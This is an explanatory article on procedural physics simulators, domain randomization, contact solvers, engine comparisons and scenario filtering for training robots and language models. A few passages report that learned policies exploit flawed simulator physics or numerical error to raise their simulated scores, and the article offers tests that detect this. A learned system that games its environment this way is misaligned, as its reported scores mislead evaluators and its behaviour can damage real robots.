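# Procedural Physics Simulators for Training and Testing Learned Agents, and the Sim-to-Real Gap

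## What procedural physics simulators are and what the sim-to-real gap is

A procedural physics simulator is a program that generates physical situations at random and computes what happens in them. Engineers use these programs to train and test robots, game-playing agents and language models. A computer can run millions of trials that would take years on real hardware and damage many robots. But no simulator matches the world exactly, so a machine that does well in simulation may do badly outside it. Roboticists call this the *sim-to-real gap*.

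### The parts and their names

Every simulator is built around a *physics engine*, a program that takes the positions, velocities and forces of bodies at one instant and computes their positions and velocities one time step later, a small fraction of a second. Repeating this step produces motion. Most laboratories use a ready-made engine. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) lists thirteen, including MuJoCo, Bullet and PhysX.

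A *scenario* is one generated situation for the physics engine to simulate, consisting of the bodies, their properties, a starting state and a goal. A *scenario generator* is a program that randomly samples scenarios according to rules. The agent can observe some of the sampled quantities, such as an object's position. Others, such as friction or motor strength, affect the outcome, but the agent usually can't measure them directly. These are called *latent parameters*.

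A number called the *seed* determines the random draws, so anyone who reuses it gets the same scenario. This makes experiments repeatable and comparisons fairer, since two agents can face identical scenarios and neither gets an easier set by luck. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea in robot learning to Ng and Jordan, who proposed in 2000 to control the state of the random number generator and reuse the same starting configurations for every candidate.

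The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in one scenario, from start to end. The *success predicate* is a short piece of code that checks whether the rollout counts as a success.

### A block on a table

Suppose a robot pushes a block along a table and lets go. The block must stop within 0.2 m of a mark 1 m away, so the success predicate accepts any stopping distance from 0.8 to 1.2 m. After the release only friction slows the block. Setting its kinetic energy, ½mv², equal to the work that friction does over a distance d, μmgd, gives

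d = v²/(2μg),

where v is the release speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The mass m cancels. The policy chooses v, and μ is the latent parameter.

If the simulator has μ = 0.4, a block released at 2.8 m/s stops at the target, 1.00 m away. On a real table with μ = 0.3, the same push sends it 1.33 m, past the target.

### Why sample scenarios instead of collecting a dataset

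A fixed dataset suits a task such as labeling photographs, because the network's answers don't change the photographs, but an agent's actions change what it faces next. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason robotics lags behind language and vision research in training data and benchmarks. They argue that static test sets cannot reflect the complexity of perceiving and acting, so most robotics problems need an environment that responds to the agent.

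*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) also describes simulation as a potentially infinite source of data. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports using 384 machines with 16 processor cores each to generate about two years of simulated experience per hour for a robot hand at OpenAI. However many scenarios a generator produces, though, the agent can only encounter conditions that the generator's rules allow. A million scenarios with μ = 0.4 contain no information about a table with μ = 0.3.

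The usual way to learn from such a stream is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error so as to collect more reward. Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*, write the problem in essentially this form:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi,\, \xi)}\left[\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]\right]$$

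Here ξ denotes the latent parameters, and p(ξ) is the distribution the generator draws them from. A rollout τ is a sequence of states s and actions a, with a reward r at each step. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The inner average is the policy's expected score under one setting of the physics, and the outer average is over all the settings the generator can produce. In practice, the program draws a new ξ at the start of each training rollout. Training one policy across many sampled settings is called *domain randomization*.

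The block example illustrates the effect of the outer average. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a miss, and the policy must choose a single release speed without knowing μ. If the generator draws μ uniformly between 0.3 and 0.4, a speed of 2.8 m/s succeeds only when μ is at least 0.33, or two thirds of the time. A speed of 2.6 m/s succeeds across the whole range. Training therefore favors 2.6 m/s, and on the real table the block stops at 1.15 m, inside the zone.

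With a wider range of 0.3–0.5, no single speed works throughout. The best is again 2.8 m/s, which succeeds in five sixths of the scenarios. All the failures occur below μ = 0.33, and the real table's friction is also below that value. A speed that maximizes average success can still fail in part of the range. A wider range is therefore not necessarily safer, and choosing a good one requires separate methods.

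### The reality gap and the performance gap

"Sim-to-real gap" covers two different quantities, and Aljalbout and colleagues define them separately. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its main components are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\ \|\ T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

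$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\ \|\ O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

T is the transition model, which gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s. O is the observation model, which gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in state s. D is a measure of how far apart two such distributions are, and the definition does not specify which measure to use. The dynamics gap is the average difference, as measured by D, between the next-state distributions in the simulator and in reality, taken over states and actions from the real environment 𝓜ᵣ. The perception gap is the same average for sensor readings, taken over real states, 𝓢ᵣ. The causes of these gaps range from simplified contact forces to worn gears.

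The *performance gap* concerns one policy π:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

J is the policy's expected discounted reward in either the simulated environment 𝓜ₛ or the real one. Releasing the block at three different speeds, with the same friction error each time, shows that the two gaps are only loosely related.

| Release speed | Simulated stop (μ = 0.4) | Real stop (μ = 0.3) | Performance gap |
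|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | 1.00 m, success | 1.33 m, miss | 1 |
| 2.6 m/s | 0.86 m, success | 1.15 m, success | 0 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.13 m, miss | 0.17 m, miss | 0 |

The last row should be read with caution, because a small performance gap doesn't by itself show that transfer succeeded. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimizing this gap, but a policy that fails in both simulation and reality has no gap either, so performance in reality must also be high. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by saying that a controller has crossed the reality gap if it reliably does its task in reality, whatever it did in simulation.

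### Why a wrong simulator can suffice and a nearly right one can fail

Jakobi's paper also gives what is still one of the clearest explanations of why transfer works. A simulation cannot include everything, and it models what it does include inexactly, but a controller needs accuracy only in the features it relies on. Jakobi called the real interactions that the designer chooses to model the *base set*, and everything the designer has to make up to complete the simulation its *implementation aspects*. A controller will transfer if it uses only the base set and can tolerate the simulation's errors in modeling those interactions.

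The designer can enforce both conditions with randomness. The made-up features vary so much from trial to trial that no controller can score reliably by depending on them. The base set varies slightly, so a controller must cope with a range of values. In the block task, the table's color would be a made-up feature, and friction would be part of the base set.

Jakobi tested this on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and at a T-junction had to turn toward the side where the light had been. The simulation was about 300 lines of C code and contained no T-junction. Instead, partway through, the program moved the simulated robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another. The infrared readings varied arbitrarily from trial to trial where this differed from a real junction, so a successful controller had to ignore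 those readings. Artificial evolution found a controller in about four hours, and it succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, across three corridor widths. The result covers only one controller and one small robot, but it is evidence against the idea that transfer requires a faithful simulator.

A policy can also estimate the latent parameters as it acts, rather than only tolerate variation in them. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a memory for this purpose, reasoning that the first moments of handling an object can reveal its weight. A robot allowed a gentle trial push could similarly estimate the table's friction and then choose its speed. Simulator accuracy still matters. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), practitioners usually calibrate the simulator to the real system first, so that the randomized versions around it cover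 the real variation.

However, a policy can fail even when the reality gap is small. For example, suppose a policy releases the block at 3.06 m/s. With μ = 0.4, the block stops at 1.19 m, just inside the zone, and earns the same reward as a perfect hit, so training does not favor a safer speed. If the real friction coefficient is 0.39, the block stops at 1.22 m and the policy fails every time.

The dynamics gap can be small on average while the simulator is badly wrong in a few unusual states, and optimization tends to find those states if they raise the score. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a learning algorithm can exploit flawed physics whenever doing so raises the simulated score, and that the resulting policy can damage the robot. When a policy is chosen because it scored best in simulation, part of that score comes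 from the simulation itself. The paper describes this overfitting with a quantity it calls the simulation optimization bias, by analogy with the bias of a statistical estimator.

### Origins

The method grew out of evolutionary robotics, which breeds controllers by repeatedly testing, selecting and mutating them. *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1993) argued for this approach on the grounds that designing control systems by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as they grow more complex. Breeding controllers takes many trials, which made simulation attractive, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They evolved controllers for the Khepera robot in simulations with no noise, with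 the noise measured on the real robot, and with double that amount, then scored out of ten how closely real behavior matched simulated behavior. For steering toward a light, the average scores were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4, respectively. One controller from the double-noise group was nearly optimal in simulation but useless on the robot, where it jittered from side to side because it had come to depend on the extra noise to drive it forward. The scores are only suggestive, since there were five controllers per condition and the researchers did the scoring themselves. They also conceded that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. Jakobi's 1997 rule of varying conditions between trials, rather than only adding noise within them, came partly from these failures.

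Researchers revived the idea two decades later with deep neural networks, starting with vision. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated hallways with random furniture, lighting and textures. It then flew through real hallways with some collisions, having trained on no real images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used deliberately unrealistic textures to train a network to locate objects. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on a real table, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Later work randomized physics. Peng, Pinto and colleagues, in *Generalizing from simulation*, reported that this made training three times slower, but they expected randomized simulators to matter more for general-purpose robots than either realistic simulators or large fleets of machines. In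 2018 Andrychowicz and colleagues got a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm after training it entirely in a simulator they called a rough approximation, scaling friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and masses by 0.5 to 1.5. Muratore and colleagues hold that this work differs from that of the 1990s because it changes the simulator's parameters directly, though Jakobi had already changed corridor widths and sensor constants with every trial. The technique is still used and still easy to get wrong. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a tendon-driven hand trained with random fingertip friction, cube inertia and joint offsets. The code also drew a random friction and mass for the cube but overwrote both before updating the model, so every policy in the paper trained on a cube with a friction of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 g.

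## How a physics engine computes motion and what it leaves out

A friction coefficient affects a simulation only through the engine's contact calculation, and two engines with the same coefficient can produce different motion. When nothing touches, computing motion is fast and well understood. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that standard algorithms need only a few microseconds for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom. Contact is harder to compute because it starts and stops abruptly and its forces depend on the motion they cause, so engines simplify it in different ways.

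### One time step

Most robotics engines advance in fixed steps, often of 1 to 10 ms. In each step the engine first adds up the forces that don't come from contact, such as gravity and motor torque. It then runs collision detection, which finds the bodies that touch or overlap and computes where they meet, which way the surfaces face, and the gap φ between them (negative if they overlap). Next, the contact solver computes the contact impulses, meaning force multiplied by time. Finally, integration updates the positions. In the notation of Le Lidec and colleagues, slightly rearranged:

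$$M(v^{+} - v) = (\tau - b)\,\Delta t + J^{\top}\lambda, \qquad q^{+} = q + v^{+}\Delta t$$

M holds the masses and inertias, q the positions, and v and v⁺ the velocities before and after the step. The motor torques are τ, and b covers gravity and the effects of rotation. The matrix J converts the robot's joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. At the start of a step, the engine has values for everything except v⁺ and the contact impulses λ.

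For the block sliding along a table, friction reduces the speed by μgΔt in every step. With μ = 0.4 and a step of 10 ms, a block released at 2.8 m/s stops after 0.986 m instead of the exact 1.000 m. It stops short because the position update uses the speed at the end of each step, which for a slowing block is lower than the average over the step. This integration error shrinks with the step size, to 1.4 mm at a step of 1 ms.

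Collision detection also introduces errors. The usual algorithms work only on convex shapes, so engines divide a hollow or branching object into convex pieces beforehand. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *CRISP* that MuJoCo replaces most meshes with convex versions. A mug entered as a single mesh would be solid, so nothing could go inside it.

### Non-penetration and friction

Solid bodies must not overlap, so φ can't be negative. A contact can push but not pull, and it can't push on bodies that are already separating. For two bodies that touch, with λ_N the impulse along the surface normal and c_N the speed at which they separate, this gives

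$$\lambda_N \ge 0, \qquad c_N \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_N\, c_N = 0$$

The last equation means that at least one of the two must be zero. Engineers call the three together the *Signorini condition*.

Coulomb's law limits the friction impulse λ_T to a fraction μ of the normal impulse:

$$\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\,\lambda_N$$

Below the limit the surfaces stick. Once they slide, friction stays at the limit and points directly against the slip velocity c_T:

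$$\lambda_T = -\mu\,\lambda_N\,\frac{c_T}{\|c_T\|}$$

The permitted contact forces, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone around the surface normal called the *friction cone*. Its half-angle is arctan μ, or about 22° for a friction coefficient μ of 0.4. A block at rest on a slope stays at rest as long as the slope is no steeper than that angle.

Together these rules form a nonlinear complementarity problem. It is hard to solve because sticking, sliding and separating contacts obey different equations, and which ones apply depends on the velocities the engine has yet to compute. The problem may also have many solutions. For instance, a rigid four-legged table can divide its weight among its legs in infinitely many ways.

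### How engines simplify contact

One approach replaces the round cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. This turns the problem into a *linear complementarity problem* (LCP), for which solvers have existed since the 1960s. The open-source engines ODE and DART use this approach. However, the pyramid makes friction depend on direction. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, the engine limits friction separately along two axes, so the total can reach √2 μλ_N along a diagonal. The block pushed diagonally at 2.8 m/s would stop after 0.71 m instead of 1.00 m. In most other directions, the pyramid also shifts the friction force toward its corners, so the force no longer points directly against the motion. Adding more sides reduces the bias but requires more computation.

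MuJoCo and Drake keep the round cone and relax the Signorini condition instead. This makes the problem convex, so it has no false minima and standard methods converge reliably. But a sliding contact can then push on a body that is moving away. Le Lidec and colleagues give the distance at which sliding bodies interact as Δt · μ · ‖c_T‖. The block sliding at 2.8 m/s would hover 2.2 mm above the table with a 2 ms step and 11 mm with a 10 ms step. They write that smaller steps control the effect and that its importance for robotics is still under debate. Kurtz and Castro (2025) argue in *CENIC* that in soft-contact engines such as MuJoCo, the gap also grows with the contact's damping setting and does not vanish as the step shrinks.

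MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, which gives the problem a unique solution. Le Lidec and colleagues object that the amount of softness has no physical justification and only helps the solver. Softness perpendicular to the contact surface lets bodies sink into each other. Kurtz and Castro dropped an unpowered model of Spot, a four-legged robot, using a 1 ms step and default settings. It sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground in MuJoCo and 6.4 mm in their own engine. The depth depends heavily on settings, and Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, attributes it to the chosen softness rather than to the engine.

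Softness along the surface causes slow slipping, because friction builds up only as the surfaces move against each other. An object that should rest on a slope therefore creeps down it. Lee and colleagues demonstrated both faults in MuJoCo with a block on a 30° slope. With μ = tan 25°, the block should slide, and it did, but it also lifted off the surface. With μ = tan 30°, it should just stick, but it crept downhill.

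*Impulse-based* solvers usually keep contacts hard and find the impulses one contact at a time. The common algorithm, projected Gauss–Seidel, computes the impulse that would correct one contact while the others stay fixed, clamps it to the permitted range, and moves on to the next. It repeats this for all the contacts until the changes are small or time runs out. Corrections spread slowly through a stack of blocks, especially if a heavy block rests on light ones. The method can also leave pairs of friction forces that squeeze or stretch an object without moving it. A simulated force sensor would register these forces, but a real one might not.

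*Position-based* methods move overlapping bodies apart directly and derive their velocities from the change in position. Lee and colleagues place Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robotics simulator, in this group and say the approach favors stability over physical consistency. Isaac Sim performed better than MuJoCo on the slope, but its errors varied with the starting position and velocity. When each block in a stack was 100 times heavier than the one below, Isaac Sim became unstable and MuJoCo oscillated. Lee and colleagues' own engine, CRISP, solves the original problem without these simplifications and handled both tests, though they chose the tests themselves.

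Published classifications of engines don't always agree. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) lists PhysX, the engine inside Isaac Sim, as an LCP engine. It also reports that recent versions of Bullet use the round cone, but Lee and colleagues list Bullet among the engines that use the pyramid. Many engines offer several solvers, so the version and settings can matter more than the engine's name.

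### Step size and solver iterations

A user can make a simulation more accurate by taking smaller time steps or running more solver iterations per step, but both make it slower. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), Bullet's solver may return an answer that hasn't converged once it reaches its maximum number of iterations, whereas Drake's must converge at every step. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that using the previous step's impulses as the first guess typically cut the iterations for stable stacks from over 50 to fewer than 10.

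Physics steps that are too large can also hurt training. Jia and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's training framework. Taking one large physics step per control step ran faster than taking four smaller ones, but the robot did not reach a competitive final reward.

Some newer engines avoid iteration. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) first computes velocities as if there were no contact, then applies a spring-and-damper correction wherever those velocities violate a contact rule. Each contact has its own formula, so a graphics processor (GPU) can compute all the corrections at once. In the paper's tests on scenes with many contacts, it had two to three times the throughput of MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo, with comparable accuracy.

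A fixed step has to be small enough for the fastest event in the scene, and the engine then uses it during quiet periods too. Kurtz and Castro's CENIC, built on Drake, adjusts the step as it goes. It computes each step twice, once as a single full step and once as two half steps, and treats the difference e between the resulting positions as an estimate of the error. If e exceeds the user's tolerance ε, the engine rejects the step and tries again with

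$$\Delta t_{\text{new}} = \Delta t \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{e}\right)^{1/2}$$

leaving aside a small safety factor. An error four times the tolerance therefore halves the step. When the error is small, the step grows.

The hardest test replayed a recording of two robot arms that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then tipped them onto a wire dish rack. Fixed time steps of 20, 10 and 2 ms all produced visible faults, such as objects passing through the rack. A fixed step of 1 ms produced none, but the simulation ran at only 21% of real-time speed. Error control with a tolerance of 10⁻³ also produced no visible faults, and the simulation ran at 342% of real-time speed. Most of the speedup came from taking long steps while little was happening.

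Error control reduces numerical error, the difference between the computed motion and the exact solution of the engine's equations, but not modeling error, such as a wrong friction coefficient or a missing effect. CENIC still doesn't guarantee that thin objects stay apart, and its friction model allows creep on the order of 0.1 mm/s at the default setting. The speed tests ran one scene at a time, so they don't show how well the method suits training on thousands of scenes in parallel.

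### The grasp-shaking test

Jia and colleagues compared engines on a task in which slipping can make a robot arm drop an object. A simulated Franka Panda arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it violently at random, with 30 trials per object. A trial succeeded if the arm still held the object at the end. MotrixSim, in the last two rows, is their own engine.

| Engine and setting | Held, 2 ms step | Held, 10 ms step |
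|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler integrator | 0/90 | 0/90 |
| MuJoCo, implicit integrator | 0/90 | 0/90 |
| MuJoCo, implicit with slip correction | 4/90 | 0/90 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 0/90 | 10/90 |
| Isaac Sim | 60/90 | 60/90 |
| Genesis | 60/90 | 60/90 |
| MotrixSim, CPU | 90/90 | 90/90 |
| MotrixSim, GPU | 90/90 | 74/90 |

The differences are large, but the table is weak evidence for ranking the engines. The paper doesn't list engine versions or contact settings for the test. An engine would get the repeated score of 60 out of 90 if it held two of the objects every time and always dropped the third, and the effective sample would then be three objects rather than 90 trials. The test also included no real arm to show whether the objects should have stayed in the gripper. MotrixSim limits friction separately along each axis, as the pyramid does, so it may grip more strongly in some directions than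 Coulomb's law permits.

In a gentler test in the same paper, the gripper held a 64 g cube still, so the vertical friction force should have equaled the cube's weight of 628 mN. MuJoCo's accuracy depended heavily on the integrator. Its average error was 1,740 mN with the Euler integrator, nearly three times the weight, but 0.039 mN with the fast implicit integrator, the same as MotrixSim's. When Jia and colleagues lowered the friction to 10% above the minimum needed to hold the cube, MuJoCo dropped it within five seconds with either integrator, while MotrixSim held it. Lee and colleagues found similar creep on the slope, so two teams have now found slow slipping in MuJoCo near the friction limit, though both have engines of their own to promote. There is much less evidence on Isaac Sim and Genesis.

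### What engines leave out

Even an exact solution of the contact problem would describe an idealized robot. Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue the effects that simulators usually omit or simplify, and the main ones are listed below.

| Effect | What happens on the real robot | Likely consequence for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flexing parts | Links and frames bend and vibrate under load | Motion differs from the rigid model |
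| Backlash | Gears have play, so a motor turns slightly before its joint does | Fine movements jitter or fail |
| Battery sag | Voltage falls under load, and with it the maximum torque | Fast movements fall short |
| Actuator lag | Torque follows the command late and not in proportion | Quick maneuvers become jerky or unstable |
| Hidden firmware | Filters and rate limits alter the policy's commands | The robot does not move as commanded |
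| Communication faults | Messages arrive late or not at all | The robot freezes or slows down |
| Wear | Stiffness and backlash change with use | Performance drifts over months |
| Heat | Motors, sensors and batteries change with temperature | Behavior changes during a long run |
| Sensor faults | Cameras distort fast motion, depth sensors lose data at edges, motion sensors drift | The policy misjudges where things are |

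How much each effect matters depends on the task. Battery sag matters most to a mobile robot near the limit of its strength and hardly at all to an arm on mains power. Some effects are easy to add. For example, a programmer can delay every command by 20 ms with a few lines of code. Hidden firmware is harder to add because manufacturers often restrict access to it.

Many simulators model sensor noise by adding independent random errors of a fixed typical size to each reading, but real errors depend on the scene and persist from one reading to the next. A depth camera that can't detect a shiny surface will miss it in every frame, so averaging frames won't help.

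Some differences between simulation and reality would remain even with a perfect model, because when many objects collide, tiny differences at the start quickly grow into large ones. In the dish-rack test, the simulated objects did not exactly follow the paths of the real ones, which Kurtz and Castro attribute partly to chaos. For such tasks, comparing the variety and frequency of simulated and real outcomes makes more sense than checking whether a single run matches.

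### Choosing an engine

Habit plays a large part in which engine researchers choose. Of the 113 methods for dexterous robot hands in Abuelsamen's survey, 54 train by reinforcement learning in simulation, most of them in Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator. Its successors, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, appear in none of the papers before 2025 and in only seven since. Sharing an engine makes code easier to reuse, but an engine's popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy on a new task.

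For tight assembly, penetration should be well below the clearance between the parts. Lee and colleagues simulated a peg entering a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance. Penetration averaged 1.35 mm in MuJoCo, more than 13 times the clearance, so the simulation did not reproduce the tight fit. They attribute this to missed contact points as well as soft contact. Isaac Sim averaged 0.02 mm but failed to complete the insertion at 0.05 mm of clearance, where CRISP succeeded. CRISP is the better starting point for such tasks, or Isaac Sim if the fit is looser.

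Training walking robots usually requires many parallel scenes more than fine contact detail, which favors GPU engines such as Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Warp. That advantage can disappear in a single crowded scene. Jia and colleagues simulated 50 humanoids in one scene and measured 1.7 steps per second for MuJoCo Warp and 1,015 for MotrixSim running on an ordinary CPU. ComFree-Sim's speed is attractive for controllers that simulate possible actions while the robot is moving. CENIC's error control justifies its extra computation when recording demonstrations with thin or stiff objects, since that work doesn't require thousands of simultaneous copies.

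These recommendations depend on particular releases. Lee and colleagues' comparison, published in September 2026, used MuJoCo 3.4.0 and Isaac Sim 4.5.0, and a later version or a different setting may behave differently, so a few short tests on the installed version are more useful than a published ranking. A block on a 30° slope, with μ slightly below and then slightly above 0.577, reveals lift-off and creep. A grasp held for a minute near the friction limit reveals slow slipping. If halving the time step noticeably changes a trained policy's success rate, the policy depends on numerical error and may have learned to exploit it. These tests can't show that the engine matches a real robot, which requires measurements of the robot's motion, but an engine that fails them is a poor candidate for that comparison.

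## Generating random scenarios and discarding the bad ones

A physics engine will simulate any scene it receives, including useless ones. If a generator starts the block from the earlier example inside the target zone, a policy can succeed by doing nothing. If a fixed wall stands between the block and the zone, no push succeeds. A generator must therefore discard scenarios that would waste training time or distort a test score.

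### Parts, joining rules and sampled quantities

The designer starts with a set of parts, such as boxes, hinges and motors. Most random combinations of parts make no physical sense, so the generator needs rules for how the parts may connect. Finally, the designer chooses which properties to draw at random and which to fix.

The value a generator draws isn't always the value that governs the motion. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, describe a generator of two-dimensional physics puzzles and the engine behind it, Jax2D. Each shape has its own friction coefficient, and the engine combines the two at a contact as

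$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2}$$

If the block and the table both have a friction coefficient of 0.4, the contact between them has a coefficient of 0.57, and a block released at 2.8 m/s stops after 0.71 m instead of the 1.00 m expected at 0.4. Keeping contact friction within a given range therefore requires sampling the coefficients with this combination rule in mind.

*Space Robotics Bench* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025) randomizes both whole shapes and single numbers, in two layers. The structural layer generates shapes, such as lunar terrain with craters, satellites of random dimensions and digging tools, when the simulation starts, with a different seed for each parallel environment. The parametric layer draws new values for gravity, inertia, friction, soil cohesion, lighting and sensor noise at the start of every training rollout. A run with 500 parallel environments would therefore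 keep the same 500 terrains throughout but use new friction values in every rollout.

### Variation that changes the physics

Two blocks hang from a string over a light, frictionless pulley. The heavier one accelerates downward at

$$a = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\, g$$

With masses of 3 kg and 2 kg, the acceleration is 1.96 m/s², and raising the heavier mass to 4 kg makes it 3.27 m/s². Lengthening the string doesn't change the acceleration, as long as neither block reaches the pulley. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) use the same contrast in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* to explain why their generator randomizes only physically meaningful quantities. A thousand scenes that differed only in string length would all be the same physics problem.

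The quantities that affect the motion vary by scenario. Doubling both masses leaves the acceleration unchanged, and the sliding block's stopping distance doesn't depend on its mass. A programmer can check whether a quantity matters by changing only that quantity, rerunning the scenario with the same seed, and comparing the motion.

Variation that doesn't affect motion can still be useful. Randomizing colors and lighting, for example, keeps a camera-based policy from relying on particular colors or lighting. But counting such variants as different physical situations would overstate how much physics the training covers.

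### Kinetix: levels built shape by shape

A Kinetix level contains only circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters, but these can represent pinball, a walking robot or a car that has to jump a gap. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one, so one success predicate works for every level. The agent acts by running motors at the joints and firing the thrusters. It sees every shape's position, mass and friction, so a level has no latent parameters.

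The generator works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty room, in which four fixed polygons form the floor, ceiling and walls.
2. It proposes a new shape, either free or attached to a shape already in the room.
3. If the new shape would collide with another at the start, it rejects the proposal and draws again.
4. It makes sure that the level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape, and at least one motor or thruster.
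5. It runs the finished level with all motors and thrusters off, and discards the level if the green shape reaches the blue one anyway.

Besides the walls, a small level has room for three shapes, one joint and one thruster. A large one has room for twelve shapes, six joints and two thrusters.

Without the overlap check in step 3, two shapes created in the same place would fly apart at the start for reasons unrelated to the task, because Jax2D pushes overlapping shapes apart at a speed that grows with the depth of the overlap. The engine ignores collisions between shapes that share a joint, since those have to overlap.

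The no-action test in step 5 removes trivial levels, such as one where the green ball hangs directly above the blue block and falls onto it. An agent would collect the reward on such a level whatever it had learned, so a test set full of them would inflate its score. Matthews and colleagues took the idea from XLand, an earlier generator of 3D game worlds. The test takes little compute because the engine is deterministic, so one run per level is enough. The test doesn't catch levels where almost any action works.

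During training, a second filter removes many of the same levels. At regular intervals the program samples 12,288 levels, lets the current agent attempt them, and keeps the 1,024 with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This quantity, called *learnability*, is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. When Matthews and colleagues removed the generator's own filtering, an agent trained with learnability selection on medium levels did about as well, probably because the selection already dropped the trivial levels. A fixed test set has no second filter, so the no-action test matters more there.

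### Sim2Reason: a small language for mechanics problems

Sim2Reason, a system by Prabhudesai and colleagues, generates mechanics problems for language models. For every scene, it must produce a simulation and a matching English description, which it does using a scene language with three levels.

A *body* is a single part, such as a block, a pulley or a sloping plane. There are 14 kinds, each with its own list of quantities to sample. For example, a pulley has only a mass, while a cylinder has a radius, a height and a mass. Each kind also has two templates with blanks for the sampled values. One is a snippet of XML, the format in which MuJoCo reads scenes, and the other is a phrase in English.

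An *entity* is a group of bodies connected in a way that makes physical sense, such as a block hanging from a fixed pulley. The language includes this level because it allows only some connections between bodies. For example, a block can sit on a prism but not the other way around. Each entity has a few connection points where other entities can attach.

A *scene* is a random selection of entities joined at those points. The program might pick a 10 kg block on a fixed pulley and a second block on a movable pulley, then run a string from one to the other. It combines the entities' XML snippets into a MuJoCo file and their phrases into a problem statement. Both use the same sampled values, so the text matches the simulation as long as the XML and text templates agree.

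MuJoCo runs the scene while the program records quantities such as velocity, acceleration and string tension. The program then picks a body, a quantity and a time at random and generates a question about the value, such as the velocity of block A after 3 s. It can also hide one of the scene's parameters and make that the unknown instead, or replace all the numbers with symbols.

#### The acceleration-spike rule

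During a run, a block may hit a pulley or slide off its plane. The problem statement describes no such event, so a solver couldn't be expected to predict the motion after it. To find these events, the program moves a window along the recorded accelerations. For the window that starts at time t, it computes the mean ā and the standard deviation σ, and it cuts the recording at t if

$$\max_{t \le i \le t+w} |a_i - \bar{a}_t| \ \ge\ k\,\sigma_t$$

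where w is the length of the window and k is 5. It asks questions only about the motion before the cut.

The rule depends on how much a reading stands out from the others in its window, not on its absolute size. If 100 readings are equal and one differs, the odd one lies about ten standard deviations from the mean, however small the difference. The window also has to be long enough, because none of n readings can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. With k = 5, a window of 25 readings or fewer would never trigger a cut.

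#### The ablation test

The last filter removes questions that a solver can answer correctly while ignoring part of the scene. The program makes simplified copies of the scene, some with one entity removed and others with a joint replaced by a rigid connection, and simulates each one. If the answer stays the same in any copy, the program discards the question. This removes about 15% of the questions.

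For example, suppose a 2 kg block rests on a 3 kg block, which sits on a frictionless table. A string runs from the lower block over a pulley to a hanging 5 kg block. If friction holds the stacked blocks together, the lower one accelerates at 4.9 m/s², and gluing them together doesn't change that. A solver that never considered the friction between them would still be right, so the filter discards the question. If the friction coefficient between the blocks is only 0.2, the top one slips and the lower one accelerates at 5.6 m/s². The glued copy still gives 4.9 m/s², so the filter keeps the question.

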